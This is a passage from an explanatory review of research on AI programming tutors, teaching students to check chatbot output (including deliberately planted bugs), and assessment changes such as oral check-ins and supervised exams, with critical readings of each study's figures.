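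Another published example contains a mistake that Liffiton and colleagues do not mention. A student wanted to print a string backwards, and CodeHelp suggested counting down from the string's length, 11 in its example. Python numbers the characters of that string from 0 to 10, so a program that starts at 11 will crash, which at least produces an error message. Liffiton and colleagues put a warning above every reply saying it might be wrong.

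Frankford, Sauerwein and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Tutoring in Software Engineering Education*, graded the replies of a similar tutor at the University of Innsbruck. The tutor ran on GPT-3.5 and had the sample solution in its prompt. Of 75 replies to first-year students working on a C exercise, 55 were useful, 13 were too general, four contained false statements and three revealed the solution. By these counts 73% of the replies were useful, although the paper reports 66.6%.

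Newer models may well follow such rules better. They can answer beginners' questions well. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), most models scored at least 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for the kind of reply a busy teacher would give. But the study warns that the models' answers can still give away solutions or contain errors, and proposes that teachers edit them before students see them.

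Even experienced teachers disagree about how much a hint should reveal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had 29 CS50 teaching assistants compare the duck's existing replies with those from a version that asked more leading questions. For debugging, they preferred the existing replies in 53% of the comparisons and the version with more questions in 46%. Those with at least two semesters of teaching experience preferred the existing replies in 46% and the version with more questions in 52%.

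### Who uses these assistants, and what they think

Many of the published evaluations measure use and opinions. Liffiton and colleagues gave 52 students in an introductory course access to CodeHelp for 12 weeks. About half the class used it each week, and one student sent more than 600 questions. Of the 45 students who answered a survey, 80% agreed that it helped them complete their work, but only 63% agreed that it helped them learn the material. Fourteen found it difficult to use, often because they did not know what to ask when they did not understand the problem. Three raised concerns about relying on it too much.

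The CS50 Duck has had far more users. After trials in 2023 with about 70 summer students and about 500 on campus, it had reached 211,000 people by November 2024, mostly through the online course. It cost about $1.50 per student per year. Midway through the fall 2023 semester, 73% of surveyed campus students called CS50's AI tools helpful or very helpful. Each student has ten "hearts", uses one for every message and gets one back every three minutes. This limit saves money and may also encourage students to think before they ask again.

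Bassner and colleagues studied the course assistant Iris in three courses in Munich with 1,655 enrolled students. Only 221 students sent it ten or more messages, and 121 of these completed the survey. Of the respondents, 92% felt comfortable asking Iris questions without worrying about being judged, but fewer than half said it understood their questions well. When asked whether they found exam tasks difficult without Iris, 27% agreed, 41% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The paper's abstract says that students feel confident in exams without Iris, which overstates these answers. The answers are also students' opinions and don't show how they performed in exams.

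Happe and colleagues had six teachers and seven learners try the Karlsruhe tutor for 30 to 45 minutes. Most found it easy to use. But the tutor was meant for pupils aged 14 to 16, and the learners' average age was almost 24.

A course assistant may also make students less careful. In the campus survey, 69% were generally or very confident that the CS50 tools' answers were accurate, although the course had told them not to assume this. Iris' *Study Results* describes a Munich experiment with 33 students in which ChatGPT users looked for confirmation from other sources more often than Iris users did. Students may reasonably trust a tool more when their university provides it, but the tool's answers can still be wrong.

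### Do hints protect learning?

The best-known experiment comparing hints with answers was in school mathematics, not programming. Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey to practise with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, and those with hints solved 127% more. In a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the hint group scored about the same as that group. Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, suggests that students with the ordinary chatbot had asked for answers, copied them and moved on.

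If students without AI had solved 20 of 50 practice problems, these figures would mean that students with the ordinary chatbot solved about 30 and students with the hints about 45. If students without AI had then scored 60 points in the exam, the ordinary chatbot group would have scored about 50 and the hint group about 60. So the hints prevented the drop in exam scores, but even solving far more practice problems did not improve what students could do alone. Programming students might respond differently, partly because they can run their code to check an answer.

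The closest equivalent in programming is a trial at the Technical University of Munich with 275 students in a first course. They had 90 minutes for an exercise on programs that do several things at once, and could use Iris, ChatGPT or only ordinary web resources. The Iris team's *Study Results* gives these averages:

| | ChatGPT | Iris | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 88 | 91 | 96 |
| Exercise score | 71.8% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
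| Frustration | 3.13 | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.64 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

All three groups knew more after the exercise than before, and they did not differ significantly in this improvement or in how well they understood code. Holding back solutions therefore lowered exercise scores without measurably improving learning. But ChatGPT caused no measurable harm that Iris could have prevented. One 90-minute session may be too short for bad habits to matter, and there was no later test. With about 90 students per group, the trial could also have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers excluded 177 of the original 452 participants through quality checks, which could have made the groups less comparable.

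According to *Study Results*, Iris was more motivating than no AI by 0.55 standard deviations. The difference between Iris and ChatGPT was 0.25 and could easily be due to chance. *Pedagogical Approach* instead gives 0.55 as the difference between Iris and ChatGPT and calls it significant.

Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in performance between students who got guiding questions from an AI model and those who got its default feedback. Students tended to prefer more direct feedback. Students helped by teaching assistants without AI did better than those whose teaching assistants could use it, apparently because the human feedback was more focused and sometimes gave away the answer. A student who gets the answer may do better on the exercise without having learned more, so this result doesn't necessarily count against hints.

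Some results for course assistants are neutral, but *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Introductory Computer Science Education* (2024) found that students who used an assistant called CodeTutor improved their final scores more than those who did not. The study followed 50 students for a semester. Because it compared students who used the tool with students who didn't, it can't show whether hints are better than solutions.

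### The Delft pilot

In *AI Literacy over Tool Design*, Azimi (2026) expected students to learn more from a limited assistant than from unrestricted AI, partly because of Bastani and colleagues' results. Azimi ran a seven-week pilot in a master's course on data analysis at Delft University of Technology, with 16 students randomly assigned to use an AI coach in their programming notebooks and 17 to use any AI tools they liked. The coach explained results and gave increasingly specific hints, but wrote no code. Students could ask for at most 25 hints and use the coach for at most 15 minutes per session, and had to write a short reflection at the end.

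The two groups did equally well on assignments and improved by similar amounts on a ten-question test of concepts. Students with the coach felt more confident, but many managed their hints badly. Some used most of their hints on the first problems and had few left for the harder ones later, while others finished the session with most of their hints unused. A few students looked at the screens of classmates who had unrestricted AI.

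This is weak evidence that the two kinds of help are equally good. With groups this small, a study could easily miss a difference of 10 points on the earlier example exam. Azimi therefore did no significance tests, and the paper doesn't give the groups' average scores. The pilot also had no group without AI, so both groups could have learned more or less than they would have without it.

Students who had their own rules for using AI, such as writing a solution first and using AI only to check it, got better marks in both groups. Azimi concludes that courses should teach students to manage their own use of AI. But stronger students may be more likely to make such rules.

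### Feedback that arrives without a question

An assistant can also offer help before the student asks. In the web development course that Mihaylova and colleagues studied, AI feedback appeared automatically after many wrong submissions, as either a hint about a single issue or a broader diagnosis. The model changed from o3-mini in autumn 2025 to GPT-5-mini and then, in summer 2026, to GPT-5.5.

In the first period, students were more likely to get their next submission right if they had received feedback. A student with a 50% chance of success without feedback would have an estimated chance of about 56% after a hint and 60% after a diagnosis. In each later period, the association was clear for either hints or diagnoses, but not both. Feedback made no clear difference to whether students eventually solved an exercise, but nearly all of them did anyway.

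Students did worse after longer messages. For every additional 205 characters (roughly two or three sentences), the estimated chance of success on the next submission fell, for example, from 50% to about 32%. Students may not have read the longer messages carefully, since half of the next submissions across all students, with or without feedback, came within a minute. But complicated mistakes probably also need longer explanations, so shortening the messages wouldn't necessarily help. Among messages of the same length, the diagnoses were followed by fewer further attempts than the single-issue hints.

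None of these results isolates the effect of the feedback. In the first period, the system assigned feedback partly at random, but the comparison group also included submissions made while feedback was switched off. In the later periods, students chose whether to receive it.

### The chatbot in another tab

A student who gets a hint instead of a solution can ask ChatGPT for the solution a few seconds later. Students have a reason to do so, because in the Munich trial they rated ChatGPT more useful than Iris for resolving problems with the exercise (4.08 compared with 3.49). Many students may not use the course assistant much even if it never refuses them a solution. In Bassner and colleagues' earlier study, 34% of the management and technology students sent Iris at least ten messages, but only 6% of the computer science students did. The researchers think this may be because human tutors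 were available. Some students may also have preferred ChatGPT, but the study can't show how many.

A course can forbid other chatbots. CS50 permits its own chatbot, the duck, but considers it academically dishonest to use tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for answers or code unless a course explicitly allows it. Teachers can enforce such a rule in a supervised room, but not easily when students work at home.

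The usual reply is that hints still help students who want to learn. One CS50 student wrote that using ChatGPT directly "would have definitely detracted from learning". In the Delft pilot, students with unrestricted AI felt that their skills were getting worse but said they couldn't stop using it because it was so efficient. A tool with limits could help students like these. Some students with the coach began asking themselves whether a question was worth a hint when they used other AI tools at home.

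This is a good reason to offer an assistant, but it reduces the benefit a course can expect. If using only hints raised a student's exam score by four points compared with using an ordinary chatbot, and a quarter of the class used only hints, the class average would rise by one point. The students who chose the hints might also be the ones who would have tried the exercise first anyway. An experiment that restricts each group to one tool measures the effect of using hints, which can be much larger than the effect of offering them.

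Some of the others may use Iris for convenience, since it already has the exercise, the code and the test results. But a coding agent can also read a student's whole project, so this advantage is shrinking. Azimi points out that companies now offer study modes in their general-purpose chatbots too. A student who gets tired of the hints can usually switch the mode off.

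## Teaching students to check what the chatbot says

A student who finds hints too slow can still get a complete answer from another chatbot, so some teachers also try to teach students to check whatever a chatbot tells them. Several courses have got students to find and fix a chatbot's mistakes. There is much less evidence that this makes students better programmers or more careful when nobody tells them to check.

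### Too few mistakes to practise on

Better chatbots give students less reason to check answers and less practice at doing so. A student who sees two wrong answers in 100 will hardly learn what mistakes look like. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, see this as a problem especially for introductory courses. Professional programmers have to review generated code because it can look right but contain subtle faults, whereas the code generated for beginners' tasks usually works.

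In 2023, ChatGPT made enough mistakes for students to practise checking its answers. Teachers now have to look for tasks that chatbots still get wrong, or themselves add mistakes to the answers.

### Planting bugs in correct code

Pădurean and colleagues planted bugs in a first-year C course at the University of Auckland in the second half of 2025. In a graded take-home lab, students described a program in words and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote it. Each reply went through these steps:

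1. The software intercepted the code and ran it against tests that the student could not see.
2. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged.
3. If the code passed, the same model got new instructions and wrote five versions with a realistic bug.
4. The software ran these versions against the hidden tests and showed the student the first one that compiled but failed.
5. If none of the five qualified, the student received the correct program. This happened about 7% of the time.

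The student could then run the code, see a failed test, and either edit the code or send another prompt. If the reply to the new prompt was correct, a bug was usually added to it too, so most students had to edit the code at some point to finish.

One task was to count the negative numbers in an array. With a planted bug, the main loop could look like this:

```
for (int i = 0; i < size; i++) {
    if (values[i] < 0) {
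        count += 2;
    }
}
```

The correct version adds 1 where the faulty one adds 2. The faulty version still gives the right answer for an array without negative numbers, so a student who tried only such an array would miss the bug. Other planted bugs started a loop one position too late or sorted in the wrong direction.

Of the 1,037 students enrolled, 917 tried at least one of the five tasks, and 897 solved the two they needed for credit. The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task. These sessions included 6,071 responses to faulty code. The table shows what students did when the first reply in a session was faulty.

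| | Fault caused by the prompt | Planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code | 45.4% | 67.6% |
| Student sent a new prompt | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Edits that led to working code | 63.3% | 92.2% |
| New prompts that led to correct code, before any new bug | 43.3% | 87.7% |
| Median size of an edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |

These differences don't mean planted bugs are better for learning. The software planted a bug only after the model had solved the task, so a small repair was always enough. After an unclear prompt, the model might have written a program for a different task. Students often responded to such faults by adding the function's name and inputs to the prompt, or task details they had left out. After planted bugs, they more often told the model how to fix the code. The preference for editing planted bugs was clear in the two most popular tasks but not in the other three.

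Nearly half of the first replies were faulty before the software planted anything, though GPT-4o-mini is well behind current models.

The lab gave students more practice in repairing code than in deciding whether to trust it. They had been warned that the model was likely to make mistakes, and they could see from failed tests when it had. When they use a chatbot at home, most of its answers are right and nothing marks the wrong ones. Students who have learned to look for a bug in every program may still not check code that is probably correct.

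The study also had no comparison group and did not test what students could do later without AI. It recorded their behaviour and opinions. About half agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than the model's. Many described the lab as good practice in debugging and understanding code, but they were answering a question about its benefits. Pădurean and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment in which only some students get planted bugs and all students later solve new problems.

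### Finding errors instead of solving problems

Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, measured later performance. In spring 2025, they randomly divided 220 students in a third-year algorithms course at Purdue University into two groups, keeping together students who normally worked together. Each of the six homework assignments had three ordinary exercises, worth 90 points in total, and a harder one worth 10. One group solved the harder exercise, while the other gave it to ChatGPT with a standard prompt, then identified and explained the errors in the answer. The groups swapped roles after three assignments.

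The researchers had tested GPT-4o several times on each of these exercises and kept only those it consistently failed. Students scored higher on homework while they were evaluating ChatGPT's answers. But the groups did not differ significantly on the midterm, the final exam or the exam problems that resembled the homework.

A teacher could therefore probably replace one exercise in four with an evaluation task without doing much harm. The study could easily have missed a small effect, because the change affected only a tenth of the homework points, and by the final exam both groups had done three tasks of each kind. The exams also tested problem solving, so students may have become better at finding errors without scoring higher.

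Dickey and colleagues cite earlier research in which students understood more after studying wrong solutions, usually alongside correct ones, especially when they had to explain the errors. They suggest asking students to find the first invalid step, explain why it fails and propose a correction. Their study did not compare this exercise with a less structured one.

Exercises that chatbots get wrong are also getting harder to find. Current models would probably solve many of the problems that GPT-4o failed in early 2025, and a teacher would have to retest every exercise after each new release. Teachers can plant bugs instead, which works however good the model is, as long as they have tests that can confirm the bug.

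### Requirements and designs

Three software engineering courses in 2023 had students work with ChatGPT's mistakes and asked them for more than the finished work. *Generative AI in the Software Modeling Classroom* (Cámara, Troya and colleagues, 2024) describes a second-year course at the University of Málaga. *Hey, ChatGPT, Look at My Work* (Badihi, Tegegn and colleagues, 2026) describes a project course at the University of British Columbia with 20 groups of four. *Using Generative AI in Software Design Education* (Jackson, Liu and van der Hoek, 2025) covers a design course at the University of California, Irvine, with 179 students in 36 teams.

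| Course | Task | What students handed in |
|---|---|---|
| Málaga | Obtain a class diagram for a theatre's software, then get ChatGPT to reproduce a given diagram | The conversation, the final diagram and a description of the problems in ChatGPT's answers |
| British Columbia | Write requirements for two possible app projects | A first draft for one project, all conversations, both final versions and an analysis of ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses |
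| Irvine | Design a traffic simulator | The design, logs of ten conversations and a written reflection |

At Málaga, 72 of the 242 students volunteered for the ChatGPT exercise. In a later exam without internet access or notes, they averaged 6.06 out of 10 for drawing a class diagram, while the others averaged 4.62. The difference is large, but the volunteers did two additional exercises and received a half-point bonus on their course grade. They may also have been more able or more motivated to begin with, and the course had no earlier test to check this. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that criticising ChatGPT's diagrams led to the higher scores.

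Cámara and colleagues compared the instructors' ratings of the diagrams with those of the 55 students who answered a survey. Agreement was best on whether relationships were missing (a correlation of 0.64) and worst on whether aggregations were correct (0.18). The correlation for missing classes was only 0.32, but over 90% of students said that all or almost all the classes were there, which leaves little variation to correlate. The low correlation for aggregations is more worrying, because chatbots are also weak at choosing the type of a relationship. Teachers who see this problem in students' critiques know what to explain again.

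At the University of British Columbia, each group proposed two projects. For one, they spent 90 minutes in a lab writing requirements without AI, then used ChatGPT (the free version, GPT-3.5) to improve them. For the other, they could use ChatGPT from the start. In the 2025 preprint of *Hey, ChatGPT, Look at My Work*, the final requirements averaged 77% when groups started with ChatGPT. When groups wrote a draft first, the requirements averaged 82% for the 13 groups that showed ChatGPT their draft and 75% for the seven that didn't. The differences were not statistically significant.

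Writing a draft first seemed to make students more critical. In 16 of the 20 projects with a draft, the group changed at least half of the main parts of ChatGPT's version, compared with seven of the 20 without one. The groups that changed more also got grades 6 to 10 points higher, depending on whether they had started with a draft. They corrected requirements that were too generic, or that listed security and performance as functions of the app. However, the higher grades may only reflect that stronger groups edited more.

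Two groups wrote good draft requirements, then made them worse by adopting ChatGPT's mistakes, such as requirements that nobody could measure. The researchers graded their drafts 92% and 86%, but their final versions got only 65% and 67%. Badihi and colleagues think ChatGPT's confident tone may have swayed these students.

The Irvine course taught design for several weeks before it required students to use ChatGPT. Students learned to concentrate on the essential problem, consider alternatives and prefer simple solutions, and they used these principles to reject suggestions from ChatGPT. One team turned down sound effects, game elements and a tutorial for the traffic simulator because they had little to do with its purpose. Others removed unnecessary classes or added relationships that ChatGPT had left out. Jackson and colleagues recommend teaching some design first for this reason, but they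 did not measure learning or try introducing ChatGPT before design.

A list of specific errors is probably the best evidence of checking among the work students submit in these courses, because a teacher can compare the list with the diagram. A conversation log shows what students asked but not how carefully they read the replies. At Irvine, only 30% of the conversations had four or more prompts, but teams with shorter conversations could have either accepted the first answer or corrected it by hand. A chatbot could now write the list of errors too, which is one reason some courses add oral check-ins.

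This evidence takes time to produce and grade. At British Columbia, staff had to grade two sets of requirements per group. The preprint suggests grading only one set, chosen at random, or having students review each other's work.

### A checking routine for each kind of task

Telling students to "check the answer" is of little use if they don't know what to compare it with. Mahmoud argues that a check should be independent enough that the model isn't just evaluating its own output. For most course tasks, the exercise text, a hand calculation or an ordinary software tool can provide such a check.

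**Class diagrams.** The student looks for a sentence in the exercise that supports each part of the diagram. Suppose an exercise says: "The library has one or more copies of each book. A member can borrow up to five copies at a time." A chatbot draws the classes Book, Copy, Member and Librarian, and one relationship:

```
Member "1" -- "0..*" Copy
```

| Part of the diagram | Support in the exercise | What to do |
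|---|---|---|
| Copy | "copies of each book" | Keep it |
| Librarian | None | Remove it, or write down why the system needs it |
| "0..*" next to Copy | "up to five copies at a time" | Change it to "0..5" |
| "1" next to Member | None, since a copy can be on the shelf | Change it to "0..1" |

This check finds things that don't belong in the diagram, but not things that are missing. To find missing things, the student has to read the exercise sentence by sentence and look for each statement in the diagram. The first sentence of the exercise, for example, connects books with copies, but the chatbot drew no line between them.

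When writing a unit test, the student works out the expected value from the exercise before looking at the chatbot's value or running the code. If a library charges 20 cents for each day a book is late, up to 5 euros, the fine for 30 days would be 6 euros without the limit, so the expected value is 5 euros. A good second test is 26 days, the first day on which the limit lowers the fine. When a test fails, the student goes back to the exercise to decide whether the test or the program is wrong, instead of changing whichever is easier to change.

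To check what a chatbot says about code metrics, the student runs a tool such as Radon and notes which counting rule the tool uses. If the chatbot suggests a change to improve a metric, the student makes the change and then runs the tool and the tests again, as in the PMD assignment.

**Programs and concepts.** Before running a program, the student predicts its result for an ordinary input and for one at a limit. This also shows whether the student understands the code. A small program can settle some questions about a language too. The chatbots in the Tartu study claimed that a Java interface cannot contain constants, but this one compiles:

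```
interface Limits {
    int MAX_LOANS = 5;
}
```

Asking the chatbot to check its own answer is less reliable. One Irvine team gave ChatGPT the assignment and its list of 12 classes, and asked whether any were missing. ChatGPT suggested nine more. Such suggestions can remind students of something they overlooked, but students still have to compare each one with the assignment.

The earlier experiments with models support checking diagrams and tests against the exercise text, but they don't show that students will keep doing so after a course stops requiring it.

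### What courses teach, and what is still only a proposal

Many new courses on software engineering with AI cover some form of checking, but fewer make it an explicit goal. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* found public learning objectives for 12 of its 23 US courses. Six courses listed following good practice in using AI, the most common objective, while five listed evaluating software or AI output and two listed judging when to trust AI.

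Of the 18 courses that published their topics, ten listed testing, seven evaluating AI and seven debugging, while ten listed coding agents and nine prompting. Grades depended mostly on projects. Of the 14 courses that published grade percentages, 12 had projects, with a median weight of 50%, six graded reviews or reflections, and three had supervised assessments. These documents don't show what teachers did in class or whether it worked, and a course may well teach checking without listing it as an objective.

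Mahmoud proposes making such evidence a regular part of every course that uses AI. Students would have to explain what the generated work does, verify it independently, modify it when a requirement changes, and account for how they used AI. The more work they give the AI, the stronger their checks should be. In a testing course, for example, students could start with tests from an LLM, justify every expected value, add the missing cases, and later deal with a planted fault. Their grade would depend on this analysis, not on the number of tests.

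Mahmoud also wants students to see many kinds of answers, including ones that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or correct for the wrong reason. This could address a weakness of the Auckland lab, where nearly every program students received had a bug. If half the programs were correct, students would also have to decide whether there was anything to repair. But Mahmoud presents the framework as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and the review gives no results from students taught this way.

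*Bringing AI into the Classroom* (Groher, Vierhauser and Weninger, 2026) offers ready-made lesson plans. In one for Python beginners, pairs of students ask a chatbot to explain part of a data-analysis library, then tell the class about something they found confusing, wrong or incomplete. For homework, they have a chatbot write code for a task, make at least two substantial changes and explain why. Six university teachers commented on the plans in interviews, and five rated the template helpful or very helpful. The researchers have not yet tested whether these lessons make students better at noticing mistakes.

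## Assessment when chatbots can do the homework

Homework grades should show what students have learned and give them a reason to practise, but they do neither reliably when a chatbot can do the homework. Teachers can test students without a chatbot, question them about work they did with one, or hold that work to a higher standard. Exams and conversations give the best evidence of what students can do alone, but exams are too short for large projects, and conversations take a lot of staff time.

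### What a homework grade shows now

Witten (2025), a statistician, received homework files that were identical except for the students' names. The assignment was to reproduce a figure showing "double descent", in which a model's error falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets larger. The submitted figures had the right font size and line types but didn't show double descent. The students saw no problem with the identical files, since they had all given an LLM the same assignment. A better model would have drawn the curve correctly, which would have made the grade even more misleading.

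Roberto Serrano's economics course at Brown University had take-home exams for the first time in spring 2026. The midterm average was 96 out of 100, compared with the 60s to 80s in earlier years, according to *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026). Many students had solved one problem in the same convoluted way as ChatGPT. Serrano then held the final exam in person, and the average was 48, according to *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026).

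The 48-point drop doesn't measure how much AI raised the midterm scores. The two exams had different questions, and 86 students had enrolled instead of the usual 30 or fewer, so the take-home format may have attracted less prepared students. Of the 40 students with a perfect midterm score, 22 dropped the course or missed the final, which is perhaps more telling than the drop in scores.

A similar problem may have affected a programming course at the University of Aberdeen. In *ai and cs teaching*, Reiter (2026) says the course has an unusual programming assessment that is hard to do with an LLM. Reiter reports that attendance fell in 2026 and the failure rate rose sharply, but gives no figures, and suspects that some weak students didn't bother with difficult material because they assumed AI would get them through.

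### Trying to catch AI use

A committee at MIT (2026) advises against relying on AI detectors, which a university might use instead of changing its assignments. Some detectors are reasonably accurate on text that comes entirely from AI, but they are unlikely to detect AI use limited to an outline or one section. Students can also use "humanizers", programs that remove the signs detectors look for.

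Detectors may mistake the writing of non-native English speakers or neurodivergent students for AI text. If 150 students each hand in four assignments and half of the 600 submissions involve no AI, even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest work will flag about three of those 300 honest submissions. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence.

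Beginners' code is probably even harder to classify than essays. There are only a few sensible ways to write the shipping function from the earlier examples, so a student's version could easily match a chatbot's.

Version histories give teachers more evidence. The history will show if a student took five minutes on an assignment that normally takes hours. But a student can copy a generated program in small pieces over an evening, and a coding agent can save its work in plausible steps. A history is more useful as a starting point for questions, such as why the student abandoned the first design.

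### Comparing the alternatives

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | Who may be at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised written exam | What a student can do alone in limited time | Rooms, supervision and marking | Slow or anxious students |
| Oral check | Whether a student can explain work and answer follow-up questions | Staff time for each student | Anxious students and those less fluent in the course language |
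| Video demonstration | Whether the product works and the student can present it | Time to record and watch it | Students without a quiet place to record |
| Project with AI allowed | What a student can produce with AI | Harder assignments and closer marking | Beginners and students with weaker AI tools |
| Version history | How the work developed | Time to review it | Students who do much of their work offline or on paper |

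A video demonstration is easier to schedule than a conversation, but a chatbot can write the script and nobody can interrupt with a question. The video is therefore better evidence that the software works than that the student understands it.

Universities disagree about supervised exams. Many MIT instructors already give exams more weight or have students write or code in class. In autumn 2026, a Berkeley professor called online exams "a waste of time" (Cawley, 2026, *'Online exams are now a waste of time'*), and Stanford students asked for in-class quizzes (The College Fix, 2026, *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating*). But when a regulator described university assessments as "not fit for purpose", one provost argued against returning to in-person exams (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*). These examples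 don't show how common the shift to supervised assessment is.

An exam can test whether a student can write a short function, trace a program or find a bug without help, but not whether they can design a large system or work in a team for three months. In a paper exam, students can't run their code. MIT's committee recommends more rooms for in-person assessment, possibly with computers that block AI. It considers current "lockdown" browsers, which block other online resources during an exam, too buggy and too much like surveillance.

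In Fortune (2025), Clay Shirky of New York University points out that time limits may favour students who think quickly over those who think deeply. The MIT committee worries that if most of the grade depends on exams, students have less reason to spend time on long assignments, where they should be learning to do careful work.

### Kästner's redesign at Carnegie Mellon

*How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes a course redesign that combines several of these methods. The course, at Carnegie Mellon University, teaches 100 to 170 students to build software around machine-learning models. Around 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave convincing answers to the reading quizzes without seeing the assigned papers, but Kästner left the quizzes unchanged. By 2026, coding agents could do every assignment.

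The learning goals have hardly changed, because the course is mainly about weighing engineering options, anticipating risks and working in teams. Kästner thinks an introductory course would have to change its goals much more. Students can use AI however they like, without disclosing it, except in written and oral exams. Kästner doesn't think a ban is enforceable, and wants students to learn to use AI responsibly.

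Students still hand in reports, which AI can write, but these only help staff navigate a solution. The course no longer gives points for written reflections on questions such as how a team could work better together. Instead, each student has a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant after every assignment.

The assignment includes examples of the questions. Students can get answers from an LLM beforehand, but they have to remember them and be ready for follow-up questions. The conversation is worth 20% of the assignment's points and is pass or fail. Quite a few students fail their first attempt, but they can try again without losing points.

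Kästner also changed the rules for resubmitting assignments after some students seemed to submit generated work without thinking about it, then fix only what the graders had criticised. Students now receive only 90% of the points they regain. A student who improves from 80 to 100 points ends up with 98, according to the syllabus for CMU's *Machine Learning in Production* (2026). That is a mild penalty, so the limit on resubmissions may matter more. Each student has eight tokens for the semester, and resubmitting an individual assignment uses three.

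In spring 2026, individual assignments made up 35% of the course grade, the group project 30%, midterm exams 25% and labs 10%. Students could replace 10 points of the exam share with class participation. The conversations about individual assignments account for only about 7% of the course grade, but they can still matter. Suppose a student uses agents to get full marks on the rest of the assignments and the project. With no points from the conversations, exams and labs, the student's total is 58%, just below the 60% needed for a D. Full marks on the conversations and labs would raise it to 75%, enough for a C without any exam points.

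### How much staff time the conversations take

For 150 students, one round of conversations takes:

150 × 15 minutes = 2,250 minutes = 37.5 hours

The spring 2026 course had eight teaching assistants, so each would spend nearly five hours on a round. If 30% of the students needed a second attempt, the extra 45 conversations would bring the total for the round to about 49 hours. The course's four individual assignments would take 150 hours without second attempts and 195 hours with them, not counting preparation and missed appointments.

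Staff save some of this time by no longer marking written reflections. At six minutes each, marking 150 reflections would take 15 hours, so the conversations would still add at least 22.5 hours per assignment. In a course the size of Auckland's, with 1,037 students, one round of conversations would take about 259 hours. A large course could question a random third of the students after each assignment, but the others would miss the conversation and any feedback in it.

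Teaching assistants may also differ in how strict they are. In Kästner's course, students with a strict assistant spend more time but don't lose points, because they can try again. The conversations are harder for anxious students, but Kästner points out that written exams are too, and that students with disabilities can get formal accommodations for both. Explaining technical work is also one of the course's goals. In a course without that goal, a student who programs well but speaks hesitantly could lose points for something the course doesn't teach.

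### Frequent practice or a few exams

Kästner mainly objects that these changes go against good evidence about teaching. Students learn better from frequent assessments that count for little and come with feedback than from a few that decide the grade. But the frequent, low-stakes work is also the easiest for students to give to AI. Kästner has seen groups do this even with discussion questions in class. Collecting answers on paper would prevent it, but would also make the exercise more stressful and delay the feedback.

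Kästner mostly keeps the low-stakes work anyway. Some students will pass without learning much, but those who want to learn will have a better course. Kästner remembers the alternative from studying in Germany, where homework was optional and one exam decided the whole grade. This suited self-motivated students, but 50% to 80% of students failed or dropped out. Those courses may have differed in other ways, so the exam wasn't necessarily the cause.

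Assessment can also be frequent, low-stakes and hard to hand over to AI. In Kästner's conversations, for example, students lose no points for a failed attempt. Kästner says that Stanford's course CS221 is testing such conversations in a controlled experiment in autumn 2026. Another Stanford course, an introduction to probability, tested a more intensive version in spring 2026.

In *What's Old Is New*, Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026) randomly assigned students with similar scores on an initial test to ordinary graded homework or to weekly tutorials. All students had the same lectures, homework problems and exams. The tutorial students also had to hand in their homework, but it was not graded. Instead, they met in groups of four with a teaching assistant or the professor for 50 minutes, and each student solved a problem at the board without notes.

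The problems were new variants of that week's homework. If a homework problem was to find the probability of a flush in poker, the tutorial problem might be to find the probability that two bridge partners hold at least ten cards of one suit. Students didn't know in advance which problem they would get. They received 0, 1 or 2 points for preparation, effort and participation, so someone who had done the homework but got stuck could still earn full marks.

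| Average exam score | Tutorials | Graded homework |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm | 72.7% | 58.4% |
| Final | 59.5% | 50.0% |

After adjustment for initial test scores, the tutorial group scored 14.9 percentage points higher on the midterm and 11.4 points higher on the final. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 5 to 24 points and 4 to 19 points. The benefit could therefore be modest or very large, but it is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. The analysis covers the 66 of 80 students who agreed to take part.

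Why the tutorials helped is less clear. The other group could attend weekly sessions of the same length but didn't have to, so some of those students spent less time with a teacher. The tutorials also combined new problems, explanation at the board, help from classmates and grades for effort. Duchi and colleagues suspect that AI had made ordinary homework less useful, but the experiment didn't test this. A student who has a chatbot do the homework will notice the consequences in the next tutorial instead of weeks later in the exam. That should also apply to programming, though the size of the benefit may differ.

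For 150 students, the tutorials would take about 32 hours a week, or 317 hours over ten weeks, roughly twice as long as four rounds of Kästner's conversations. Some of this time would replace office hours and marking. Duchi and colleagues estimate that to run the tutorials, a university needs fewer than four students per hour of weekly teaching-assistant time. Stanford has 1.5 to 2, while the large public universities they looked at have about 3 to 4, so some of those would barely have enough assistant time.

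MIT's committee also recommends oral exams, homework paired with conversations in class, and portfolios of a semester's work. It acknowledges that these may require more teaching assistants or smaller classes. The committee based its advice largely on discussions, surveys and existing research, so the Stanford experiment is stronger evidence that such a change can improve exam results.

### Projects with AI allowed

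A project can show whether students can build something useful with AI, which an unaided exam can't. Clift and Petrovska (2025), in *Learning without Limits*, describe such a project in a final-year course at Swansea University. Thirteen degree apprentices had seven weeks to develop a mobile app of their choice and then took an oral exam. Their marks depended on the finished app and on how well they understood its components, not on the code itself.

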